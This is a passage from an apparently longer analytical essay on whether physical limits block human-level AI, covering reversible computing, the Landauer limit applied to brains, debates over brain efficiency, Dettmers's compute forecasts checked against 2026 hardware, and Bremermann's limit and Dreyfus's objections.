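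David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who works on the physics of computation, doubts that reversible computing saves any energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he argues that anyone who wants to use the machine again has to erase everything it stored along the way, as well as the old input. Riedel rejects objections of this kind because in most interesting computations the input and output are far smaller than the intermediate results. Riedel seems to be right about long computations, since Bennett's reverse run undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. But Wolpert's point about inputs still stands, so a machine in regular use always needs some energy to erase old inputs.

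Reversible logic has a more practical benefit in electronic chips. A chip stores a bit as charge on a small capacitor. Connecting a capacitor of capacitance C directly to a power supply at voltage V wastes ½CV² as heat, and draining it wastes another ½CV². If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the current is only CV/t, and a wire with resistance R releases about (RC/t) × CV² of heat, so doubling the time halves the heat.

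The charge can flow back to the supply just as gently, but only if the circuit still holds the information needed to keep the right path open. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, concludes that losing a bit therefore dissipates about as much energy as a whole switching operation, far more than kT ln 2. This partly answers Riedel's remark that reversible logic is not worth the trouble while chips waste thousands of times kT on every operation, because keeping the information allows a chip to recover much of that energy.

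The main drawback of reversible circuits is that they must run slowly to save energy, with energy use falling roughly in proportion to speed. In 2022, Hannah Earley calculated how the heat from a reversible computer falls as it slows down. These circuits also need extra wires, and extra steps to undo each computation. AI is a promising use for them because many slow processors can share its work, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains in an article on Earley.

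Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company that tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. The chip used around 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works at Vaire, says that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings back and forth. But the logic on the company's first chip was simple, mostly shift registers and adders, as Earley told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*. Vaire was still working on prototypes in 2026, according to Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI's looming energy crisis*. The company's *Whitepapers* page states a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A saving of 30% is far smaller than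 the 4,000-fold reduction in the Fanatical Futurist headline, and the test is little evidence of whether reversible chips will ever compete on speed and cost.

### The same limit applied to the brain

The Landauer limit applies to brains as well, though people usually cite it as a ceiling on machines. At body temperature (310 kelvins), erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts (Stiefel and Coggan assume 12) can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith's "limit method" uses this number to set an upper bound on the computation a machine would need to match the brain. If one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain.

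Used this way, the limit counts against arguments that assume matching a brain takes a very large amount of computation. Sandberg's figure of 10^22 operations a second, derived from Krauss's 10 terawatts, exceeds the cap. The cap is not far beyond present hardware. At the B200's rated efficiency, the 946 megawatts of the largest AI data centre would support about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or somewhat less after allowing for the other parts of the servers. About five such sites could supply the arithmetic for one brain even if the brain used all its energy to erase bits at the Landauer limit.

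The weak step in the argument is converting erasures to FLOP/s. In theory, a brain could do a lot of computing while erasing very little. Factoring a product of two primes, for example, loses no information, since multiplying the factors recovers the product, but it can take an enormous number of FLOPs. Carlsmith therefore also needs to claim that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to capture it.

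Riedel supports the first claim with an example. When a rock flies at someone's head, trillions of photons carry its position and speed to the eye, and the brain has to reduce that input to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding almost all of the information. Riedel is very confident about the cap on erasures and considers the step to FLOP/s reasonable, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much overhead. He thinks there is a small chance that it can't, although he would find that "fairly shocking".

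Wolpert is more cautious about the calculation. Landauer's principle concerns the drop in entropy at each step, but a brain constantly takes in new information and performs many computations at once while its total entropy hardly changes. The brain also exchanges heat with several surroundings at different temperatures, and its bits are correlated with each other. Wolpert says that a rigorous version would require a large research project, but he accepts the estimate as a first pass and thinks that anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to address it. He says emulation could take much more computation, because silicon may struggle to simulate things that the brain's chemistry does directly.

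Both physicists expect the true figure to be far below the cap. Riedel points out that much of the brain's energy goes into keeping cells alive. Wolpert notes that a nerve cell uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. He has found, however, that ribosomes, which assemble a cell's proteins, come within about a factor of 100 of the limit.

Carlsmith gives more weight to evidence of this kind than to Landauer's principle. A typical nerve pulse in the cortex releases at least ten billion kT. ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, releases about 25 kT when it breaks down, so a brain running on 20 watts can use at most 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them for the equivalent of one FLOP, which lowers the cap to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that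 arguments like this do not rely directly on the Landauer limit, so the cap is a well-supported estimate rather than a law of nature.

### Whether brains are already close to the limit

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2022, argues from physical limits that conventional machines cannot become vastly more efficient than brains, because the brain is already within about a factor of ten of the lowest energy use possible for a device of its size. Cannell does not deny that human-level AI is possible. If he is right, however, it becomes feasible only near the end of progress in conventional chips, with little room afterwards for sudden gains from better hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had put the brain about a factor of a million from the limit, which would leave much more room for such gains.

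The brain looks even less efficient than Yudkowsky said when measured against kT ln 2 alone. If its 20 watts are spread over 10^15 signals between nerve cells per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, each signal uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, about seven million times the limit for one bit. Cannell attributes most of this gap to other energy requirements that he considers unavoidable.

One of these is reliability, because a bit held with only about the Landauer energy flips at random almost half the time. Cannell therefore estimates that a reliable bit needs about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), roughly fifty times the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, objects that a device needs this energy to hold the bit but can in principle recover all of it except kT ln 2. Cannell answers that every conventional computer wastes this energy,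 and so does the brain.

A larger energy requirement comes from the way the brain multiplies. Cannell argues that the junctions between nerve cells represent numbers by the size of a current, and that precision equivalent to 8 bits takes about 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise. According to the reply, one multiplication therefore takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while a machine could multiply digitally with a minimum of less than a third of an electronvolt. That minimum is too low, because it counts only the erasure of the two inputs. With the 512 erasures that Carlsmith cites for a standard 8-bit multiplication, the minimum is nearly 10 electronvolts, still about 600 times less than the 6,000 for the brain's method.

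Cannell also argues that sending a bit along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy. He models the wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that each use energy to copy the bit to the next. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which fits real chips well. But moving a bit does not erase it. The reply gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

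A commenter called spxtr tested the idea on a real cable. A hundred metres of a particular coaxial cable turn 0.906 watts of a one-watt signal into heat, while the signal that gets through can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The cable therefore uses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. This shows that no general law of physics imposes Cannell's minimum on wires, although it doesn't show that chips can do as well, because a thick cable differs from a wire on a chip.

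Cannell acknowledged that light and superconductors can carry signals with much less loss, but called both impractical inside a chip. The reply's main objection is to this step. An argument from thermodynamics is powerful because it applies to every future invention, but calling two known methods impractical rules out only those two, and only until someone makes one of them work. Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his claim is about a familiar type of technology rather than what the laws of physics allow.

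Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a public contest to check the argument, announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which attracted more than a hundred detailed comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and a commenter called DaemonicSigil each won $150, some of it from Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel judged the entries as a self-described layman and rewarded new and substantial technical arguments, so the prizes do not establish who was right. His change of mind is slightly better evidence. He had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but after the contest he thought the tile model of wires "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

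Byrnes rejected that model because the voltage along a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises everywhere at practically the same time. The parts of the wire never hold different values, so there are no separate bits to overwrite and no entropy to remove.

### Using more power instead

Even if Cannell were right about efficiency, a machine does not have to be as efficient as a brain to match its abilities. One commenter on the contest announcement did not think the question was important, because a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still run on cheap electricity. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost two dollars an hour, well below the American minimum wage.

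Cannell largely agrees. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, he estimated that a brain-sized network on the graphics chips of the time would need about a kilowatt per copy, 100 times as much as a brain uses. He wrote that this "doesn't matter much", because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. He thought the missing piece was knowledge of the right algorithms.

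When another commenter suggested making more chips, Cannell replied that this takes time and money, and that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end chips a year. This was a fair point about how fast AI could grow in 2023, but supply has since increased a great deal. The largest AI data centre of 2026 has enough power for several hundred thousand B200s.

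## Arguments that chips will stop improving before they match the brain

Cannell expected ordinary chips to come close to the brain's efficiency before they stopped improving. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large neural networks run on cheap hardware, expected chips to stop well short of the brain's computing power. He made the argument in 2015 and again in December 2025, and gave dates both times.

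### How Dettmers estimated the brain's computation

In 2015 Dettmers responded to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that computers would match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and that human-level AI would follow by about 2030. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of nerve cells by the number of synapses on each (the junctions where a cell receives signals) and by the firing rate. With 86 billion cells, 10,000 synapses per cell and 200 firings a second, all in line with Dettmers's figures, this gives 1.7 × 10^17 operations a second.

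Dettmers thought this left out most of what a nerve cell does. Synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres that carry incoming signals to the cell body, and by 2013 experimenters had shown that pulses arising in the dendrites matter for processing information. A branch can therefore process its inputs before they reach the cell body. Dettmers compared a single nerve cell to a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides a small filter over its input. He also had to choose how many time steps the filter would cover. People take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, or 2.4 to 6 frames of video, so he chose five.

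His total was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times the simpler estimate. Using five time steps for the synapses and five for the branches multiplies the estimate by 25, and the remaining factor of 250 corresponds to the number of branches on each cell. He called the total a lower bound because it ignored the proteins, gene activity and supporting cells that also affect how the brain processes information.

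Steven Byrnes, who later won a prize in the contest over Cannell's essay, examined this multiplication in 2021. Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every synapse-branch pair, although most synapses are not on any given branch. Byrnes would process each synapse once and then combine the results on each branch, so the two counts are added rather than multiplied. A cell with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches then needs about 10,000 calculations per step instead of 2.5 million.

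Byrnes also rejected the factor of 25 for time, because a program can store the cell's current state and update it at each step instead of pairing five past moments with five others. Most synapses receive nothing at any given moment, which cuts the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Altogether, he put the overestimate at about 50,000-fold, which would lower the figure for the brain to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He asked readers not to treat that as his own estimate, since he had only tried to show that Dettmers's was too high.

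The lower figure falls within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith got by adding up the work of synapses and cells. He thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain's performance takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers's minimum is close to that figure, which Carlsmith considered an extreme maximum.

### Why an impossibility argument needs a lower bound

Showing that machines cannot match people requires a lower bound on the computation needed for the task, meaning an amount below which no program could do it. Dettmers had a lower bound on the computation done by the brain, and even a correct count of the brain's operations would not have given him the bound he needed. If a computer can reproduce everything that matters in a brain with 10^21 FLOP/s, then 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance. That makes it an upper bound on what the task requires, because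 another method might need less computation.

Useful lower bounds on the computing power needed to match a person are very hard to find. One lower bound is the speed at which a person can carry out a computer's instructions by hand, because a machine that matches people must be at least that fast. With pencil and paper, that speed is less than one operation a second.

Dettmers's own method suggests that less computation than he estimated might be enough. He noted that brain simulators model the flow of charged particles with a crude approximation, which takes little computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real cells. He based his estimate on convolution instead, which takes far more computation, because a network built that way can learn. That choice of algorithm was reasonable for someone interested in learning, but the simulators' approximation would have given a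 lower estimate.

Dettmers anticipated the objection that better algorithms might exist and called it arrogant. In his view, evolution had optimised the brain so thoroughly for the available calories that people were unlikely to do better with a simpler design. He also complained that nobody could ever disprove the claim that better algorithms exist. This is a fair complaint against anyone who promises such algorithms, but his own prediction of failure depended on their not existing. By 2021 he had gone further and written that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", a conclusion that has even greater need of a lower bound on the computation required.

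In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AI, if somebody already knew how to build one and had spent a few years making it efficient. Such a computer does about 10^14 FLOP/s, a ten-millionth of Dettmers's figure. Byrnes admitted he didn't know the answer, and nobody has such an AI to test.

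### The 2015 dates and the computers of 2026

To estimate the supply of computation, Dettmers started from Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest supercomputer. It reached 34 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the test used for the official ranking, but only 0.58 × 10^15 on HPCG, a stricter benchmark that he preferred. HPCG requires a computer to move a lot of data for each calculation, as many scientific programs do.

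Getting from there to his brain figure would take 21 doublings. He put the date at 2037 if growth followed Moore's law (he must have assumed a doubling time of about a year), 2053 if the doubling time was 1.8 years, and 2078 if it was three years. He thought 2078 might be quite accurate and that even a date after 2100 was plausible. His reasons included electrons leaking between circuits by 2017, transistors only a few atoms across from around 2025, slow progress in memory and networks, and the price of electricity.

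How these dates look in 2026 depends on the measure of computing power. The American supercomputer El Capitan led the HPCG ranking in 2025. The Meta figure in the table is the speed its chips reached while training a large model. The last two rows instead give the peak speeds of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s. The figure for Colossus 2, the 946-megawatt Memphis site mentioned earlier, is an upper limit because it assumes the B200's rated efficiency.

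| Computer and measure | FLOP/s | Share of Dettmers's brain figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2, HPCG benchmark, 64-bit numbers | 5.8 × 10^14 | 1/1,900,000 |
| El Capitan, HPCG benchmark, 64-bit | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1/62,000 |
| Meta's training run in 2025, speed achieved, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1/86 |
| New Carlisle, peak, 16-bit | 7 × 10^20 | 65% |
| Colossus 2, peak, 16-bit | up to 2 × 10^21 | up to 190% |

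The largest data centres, measured by peak speed, reached Dettmers's figure for the brain about eleven years before his earliest date. But his forecast was close to right on HPCG, the benchmark he used. HPCG performance doubled about every two years from Tianhe-2 to El Capitan, and at that rate it would reach his figure around 2060.

Dettmers chose HPCG because he thought peak speeds were misleading. He also expected neural networks to do even worse than HPCG on large machines, because the processors have to exchange so much data, but he was wrong. According to an announcement quoted by Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, Meta ran 32,000 graphics chips at 390 × 10^12 FLOP/s each while training its Llama 4 Behemoth model. That is about a fifth of an H100's peak for 8-bit numbers, whereas Tianhe-2 reached less than a fiftieth of its ranked speed on HPCG. Neural networks do better because they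 mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a chip can reuse each number many times after loading it.

Meta's run was about 21,000 times as fast as Dettmers's starting figure, so speed doubled every eight or nine months over the decade. Part of that growth came from using 8-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, which is legitimate if less precise arithmetic is enough, as it mostly is for neural networks. At the same pace, a single training run would sustain 10^21 FLOP/s around 2030.

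Much of the rest came from spending. Dettmers called power consumption the biggest hurdle, noting that Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts and cost about $23 million a year in electricity. Colossus 2 has about 40 times as much power for its computers, which would cost around $900 million a year at the same price. He ended by asking whether people were prepared to pay, and they were.

His technical worries were more accurate. He wrote that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, was almost static. It has since risen about 24-fold, from 336 gigabytes a second on the Titan X of 2015 to 8,000 on the B200, but rated arithmetic speed rose about 350-fold, so memory did fall further behind. He based his next argument on that gap.

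### The argument of December 2025

Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) no longer mentions the 10^21 figure. It starts by arguing that people who discuss AGI in the abstract forget that computation is physical. A processor has to move data from distant places to the circuits that use it. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than data movement does.

He illustrates this with caches, the small memories built into a processor. A large cache uses the same technology as a small one but is slower because the signals have further to travel. Memory now takes up most of the area of a modern chip. According to Dettmers, engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 FLOP/s, but it would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He overstates the effect of distance when he says that the delay in moving data grows with the square of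 the distance. This is true of a bare wire, but chip designers insert amplifiers that keep the delay roughly proportional to the distance.

His next premise is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, so each equal step of improvement takes a multiple of the resources used for the one before. His example is particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have mostly ruled out theories. He accepts that larger AI models perform better. For years, he says, graphics chips improved exponentially, which cancelled the exponential rise in cost, so AI companies got steady progress for steadily rising budgets.

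Dettmers thinks this has ended. He says graphics chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and since then manufacturers have added features that can each be used only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thinks no such features are left. He expects better ways of connecting chips in a rack to help until 2026 or 2027. He concludes that scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

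He also requires AGI to do physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. This is a higher standard than human-level AI as defined here, which covers only intellectual work. He argues that robots need training data from the physical world that is too expensive to collect. Some of his examples are more about demand than feasibility. He would rather fold his own laundry than have a robot do it badly, and he says that sewing sleeves onto T-shirts remains unsolved but is not worth much money.

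The main weakness of Dettmers's 2025 argument is that it includes no estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs. His 2015 argument included one, though it was doubtful. Diminishing returns mean that each step takes more resources than the last, but they don't show how many steps remain. One or two more years of scaling might be enough if human-level AI needs ten times the computation of the best system of 2025, but scaling alone will fail if it needs a million times as much.

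He does think AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, should write more than 90% of code and text. He added that AI had produced over 95% of the wording of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from thoughts he dictated. He had also spent more than 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, but found that doing it by hand was faster.

### Dan Fu's reply about unused capacity

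Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California San Diego and works on chip software at the company Together AI, answered within days in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu says that the best training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also calls existing models a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older chips and had barely begun to use clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest ones.

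The 20% figure agrees with Meta's numbers and does show unused capacity, but perfect use of the hardware would make training only five times faster. Epoch AI estimates that training computation grew by about that factor each year from 2020. Running models has more room for improvement, perhaps a factor of 10 or 20. These gains are also of the kind Dettmers describes, because utilisation cannot rise above 100%.

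The two also disagree less about the cause than their titles suggest. Chips stand idle largely because they are waiting for data, the problem Dettmers emphasises. Fu treats the waiting as an engineering problem that better software can reduce, while Dettmers treats it as a physical limit that engineers have nearly reached. They debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and according to the programme's description both stressed how useful agents had become. Fu said that agents could already help write the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. If so, AI can help recover the unused capacity.

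In discussing the lag, Fu predicted that models trained on newer hardware would be noticeably better. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence on this.

### Whether chips stopped improving

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the cost of running large language models on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, and on its predecessor, Hopper. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens (word fragments) per dollar, depending on how fast each user needed a reply. Much of the gain came from linking 72 chips so closely that they could share one model.

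A later comparison between two versions of Blackwell is more revealing, because the chips are so similar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found that the newer rack had at best 1.5 times the arithmetic speed and cost 1.2 times as much to operate, which would imply at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar. The measured advantage was as high as 2.31 times, because the newer chips had more memory, which allowed the work to be divided more efficiently. Dettmers had identified memory as the bottleneck.

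Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page shows a similar effect across the industry. It estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' rated 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Useful work per unit of rated computing power therefore rose by nearly 80%. If data movement were already limiting chips as much as Dettmers believes, useful work should have grown more slowly than rated computing power.

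Taken plainly, Dettmers's claim that graphics chips peaked in performance per cost around 2018 is refuted by these results. He could reply that better links and more memory are on his list of features that can be used only once. But adding a new feature every two years for long enough would still be continued progress, so his claim is interesting only if the list is complete. Nvidia had designed both versions of Blackwell before he wrote his essay, so testing whether the list is complete will require benchmarks of later generations.

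Other forecasters also expect chips to stop improving, though later. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumed that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, and projected that graphics chips would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. The B200 is just below the bottom of that range. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips of the present kind could still improve about 100-fold, and that technology close to the Landauer limit could bring the total to a million-fold. It estimates that better software could add another factor of about 10^12. The software estimate is very speculative, but Dettmers's argument depends on that factor being close to one.

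### Whether scaling stopped working

Dettmers wrote that the gains from scaling in 2025 "were not impressive" and that 2026 and 2027 needed to go better. He had earlier suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau.

The best public evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its success by the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the token that comes next. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the loss of the company's models since 2022 on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for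 the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concluded from OpenAI's data that pretraining had not plateaued. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gave less weight to the acceleration, because OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years and its president had described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, the company fixed its problems, applied the backlog of ideas and then used computing power it already had. That seems plausible, and it would make the sevenfold figure a poor guide to 2027. But it does not show a plateau, since even averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell roughly twice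 as fast as it had before February 2026.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time. He cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model can therefore improve a great deal without any change in its pretraining loss.

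Measures of what models can do are mostly consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed steady progress instead. These results count against the suggestion that progress had already levelled off by the end of 2025. They are still compatible with the premise that linear progress needs exponential resources, because resources did grow exponentially.

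### Claims that are not yet due

Dettmers predicted that scaling would run out by the end of 2026 or 2027, so it is too early to score that forecast. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* offers a competing forecast, that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest in Epoch AI's list of key findings. Reaching it would take a little under four years of growth at five times a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the largest runs of 2028 are much larger than those of 2027, and produce better models as a result, Dettmers will have been wrong about the date.

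His predicted limit on improvements from connecting chips in racks can also be tested in 2027. The three dates from 2015 remain unsettled by the benchmark he chose, and the earliest is still eleven years away. He gave no date for the claim that robots will have only a limited economic effect or for the claim in the essay's title.

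## Arguments that the computation needed exceeds any physical computer

Measured by peak speed, data centres reached Dettmers's estimate for the brain within eleven years. Other critics argue that faster hardware will never be enough, either because intelligence needs more computation than physics allows any machine or because no amount of computation would produce it.

### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed in *Optimization through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He counted a bit as processed when it passes through a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

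A computer has to represent information physically, and Bremermann supposed that it does so with amounts of energy. If the machine and its power supply have a total mass m, Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the total energy available. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as Bremermann used it, means that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE seconds, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). The machine uses its energy best by dividing it into portions of size ΔE, each representing one bit by its presence or absence. It then has mc²/ΔE bits and can read each one once every h/ΔE seconds. The ΔE cancels, so the maximum rate is mc²/h bits per second.

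One gram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10^13 joules, so the formula gives 1.4 × 10^47 bits a second, which Bremermann rounded up. A computer with the mass of the Earth (6 × 10^27 grams), running for ten billion years, could process about 10^93 bits. He called the limit a conjecture and admitted his argument did not cover every complication. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a bound of the same form, energy divided by Planck's constant, on how fast a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another.

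The total of 10^93 is small compared with the number of possibilities in some ordinary problems. Each cell added to a grid of black and white cells doubles the number of possible pictures. A 3 by 3 grid allows 512 pictures, and an 18 by 18 grid, about the size of a small computer icon, allows 3 × 10^97. The Earth-sized computer could not list them all even if each picture took only one bit. Bremermann's own examples were a mosaic of 100 by 100 cells, with about 10^3000 patterns, and chess, with about 10^120 possible sequences of moves.

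He concluded that speed alone would not solve the problems researchers then had with pattern recognition and theorem proving. He was right, and the programs that later succeeded do not search exhaustively. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, or 4 × 10^10 in three minutes. It looked a limited number of moves ahead and used a formula to judge the positions it reached. A neural network that recognises pictures does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each one, without checking every other picture it might have received.

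Training a neural network is also a search, but a guided one. A network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, and training tries a few million of them at most. At each step, calculus gives the direction to change each number to reduce the error. Bremermann knew that a search could be guided, and he spent the second half of his paper on another guided method, modelled on evolution. By his estimate, human DNA has about 2^10,000,000,000 possible sequences. Natural selection can have tried only a minute fraction of them, yet it produced human brains on a planet subject to his limit.

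In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, applied the limit to simulating the brain. He was replying to the argument that a computer must be able to reproduce the brain because the brain obeys physical laws that a computer can calculate with. Dreyfus cited Bremermann's figures and suggested that the laws of physics might rule out such a large calculation.

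Whether simulating a brain would take more computation than any physical computer could perform depends on how exact the simulation has to be. Suppose a program treats the brain's roughly 10^26 atoms as tiny balls and updates each one every 10^-15 seconds, using 1,000 operations per update. Simulating the brain in real time would take 10^44 operations a second. Bremermann's limit allows a computer that weighs as much as a brain about 2 × 10^50 bits a second, which is enough even if each operation moves several hundred bits. Heat is a much tighter constraint. If each operation erased a single bit at the Landauer limit, the computer would need 3 × 10^23 watts, nearly a thousandth of the Sun's output.

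An exact quantum-mechanical simulation would be far more demanding. On an ordinary computer, the number of values to store generally doubles with each added particle, even if a particle has only two possible states, so about 310 particles exceed 10^93. Dreyfus was therefore almost certainly right that nobody will simulate a brain atom by atom on a conventional computer, although Bremermann's limit is the main obstacle only for the exact quantum version. This objection applies to one very detailed kind of emulation, and a machine could match the brain's performance without simulating every atom.

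### Whether nature calculates

Dreyfus also argued that the brain need not be calculating at all. In a passage quoted in Topper's *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* (2023), he called it absurd to suppose that planets must be "solving differential equations" to circle the Sun. Physicists use the equations to describe the motion, but the planets do not solve them to move. Similarly, a soap film stretched across a wire frame takes a shape with a small surface area without calculating it, even though that shape is hard for a mathematician to calculate.

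Topper argues that if the brain produces intelligent behaviour without computing it, the brain's existence is no evidence about how much computation a digital machine would need. The amount could be modest or hopelessly large. This is a good objection to inferring the feasibility of intelligent computers directly from the existence of brains.

In the end Topper rejects the argument, partly because nature's solutions take resources and are not always correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that people can set up a soap film so that finding the smallest possible surface would solve an NP-complete problem, one of a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. In such cases the film settles into a surface that is smaller than similar surfaces but not necessarily the smallest possible.

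He also relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a digital computer can simulate any physical system efficiently, meaning that the computation needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The only known exceptions involve certain quantum algorithms. If the brain does not use those, the computation needed to simulate it should not grow exponentially with its size.

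This reply makes a hopelessly large requirement unlikely, but it doesn't establish how large the requirement is, since an efficient simulation can still take a million times as many steps as the process it simulates. Dreyfus's observation about planets is correct, and it weakens arguments made by critics of AI as well as by its defenders. For example, it undermines Stiefel and Coggan's energy estimate, which treated a simulator's arithmetic as work the brain has to do.

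### Continuous brains and digital machines

The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane varies continuously, while a digital computer works with a finite set of numbers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a digital machine, and that a small error in the size of one nerve pulse could make a large difference later. But he proposed to judge machines by the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that the questioner could not use the difference between a continuous system and a digital one to tell them apart.

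His example was the differential analyser, a machine that solved equations with continuously turning shafts and wheels. If asked for π, it would give a slightly inaccurate answer, and no digital computer could predict exactly which one. But a digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 a little more than half the time, and the questioner could not then tell the two machines apart.

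Noise makes the difference smaller still. Bremermann cites a formula by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which says that a continuous signal can carry at most its bandwidth times log2(1 + S/N) bits a second, where S/N is signal power divided by noise power. A signal with a thousand times the power of the noise can carry about ten bits a second for each hertz of bandwidth. Other cells can distinguish only a limited number of values in a nerve signal, even if it may take infinitely many in theory.

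The science writer Roger Highfield revived the argument in September 2026 in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*. The article is mainly about whether machines could be conscious, but its technical point would also matter for performance if brains had to be simulated exactly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation with rounded numbers and got completely different weather.

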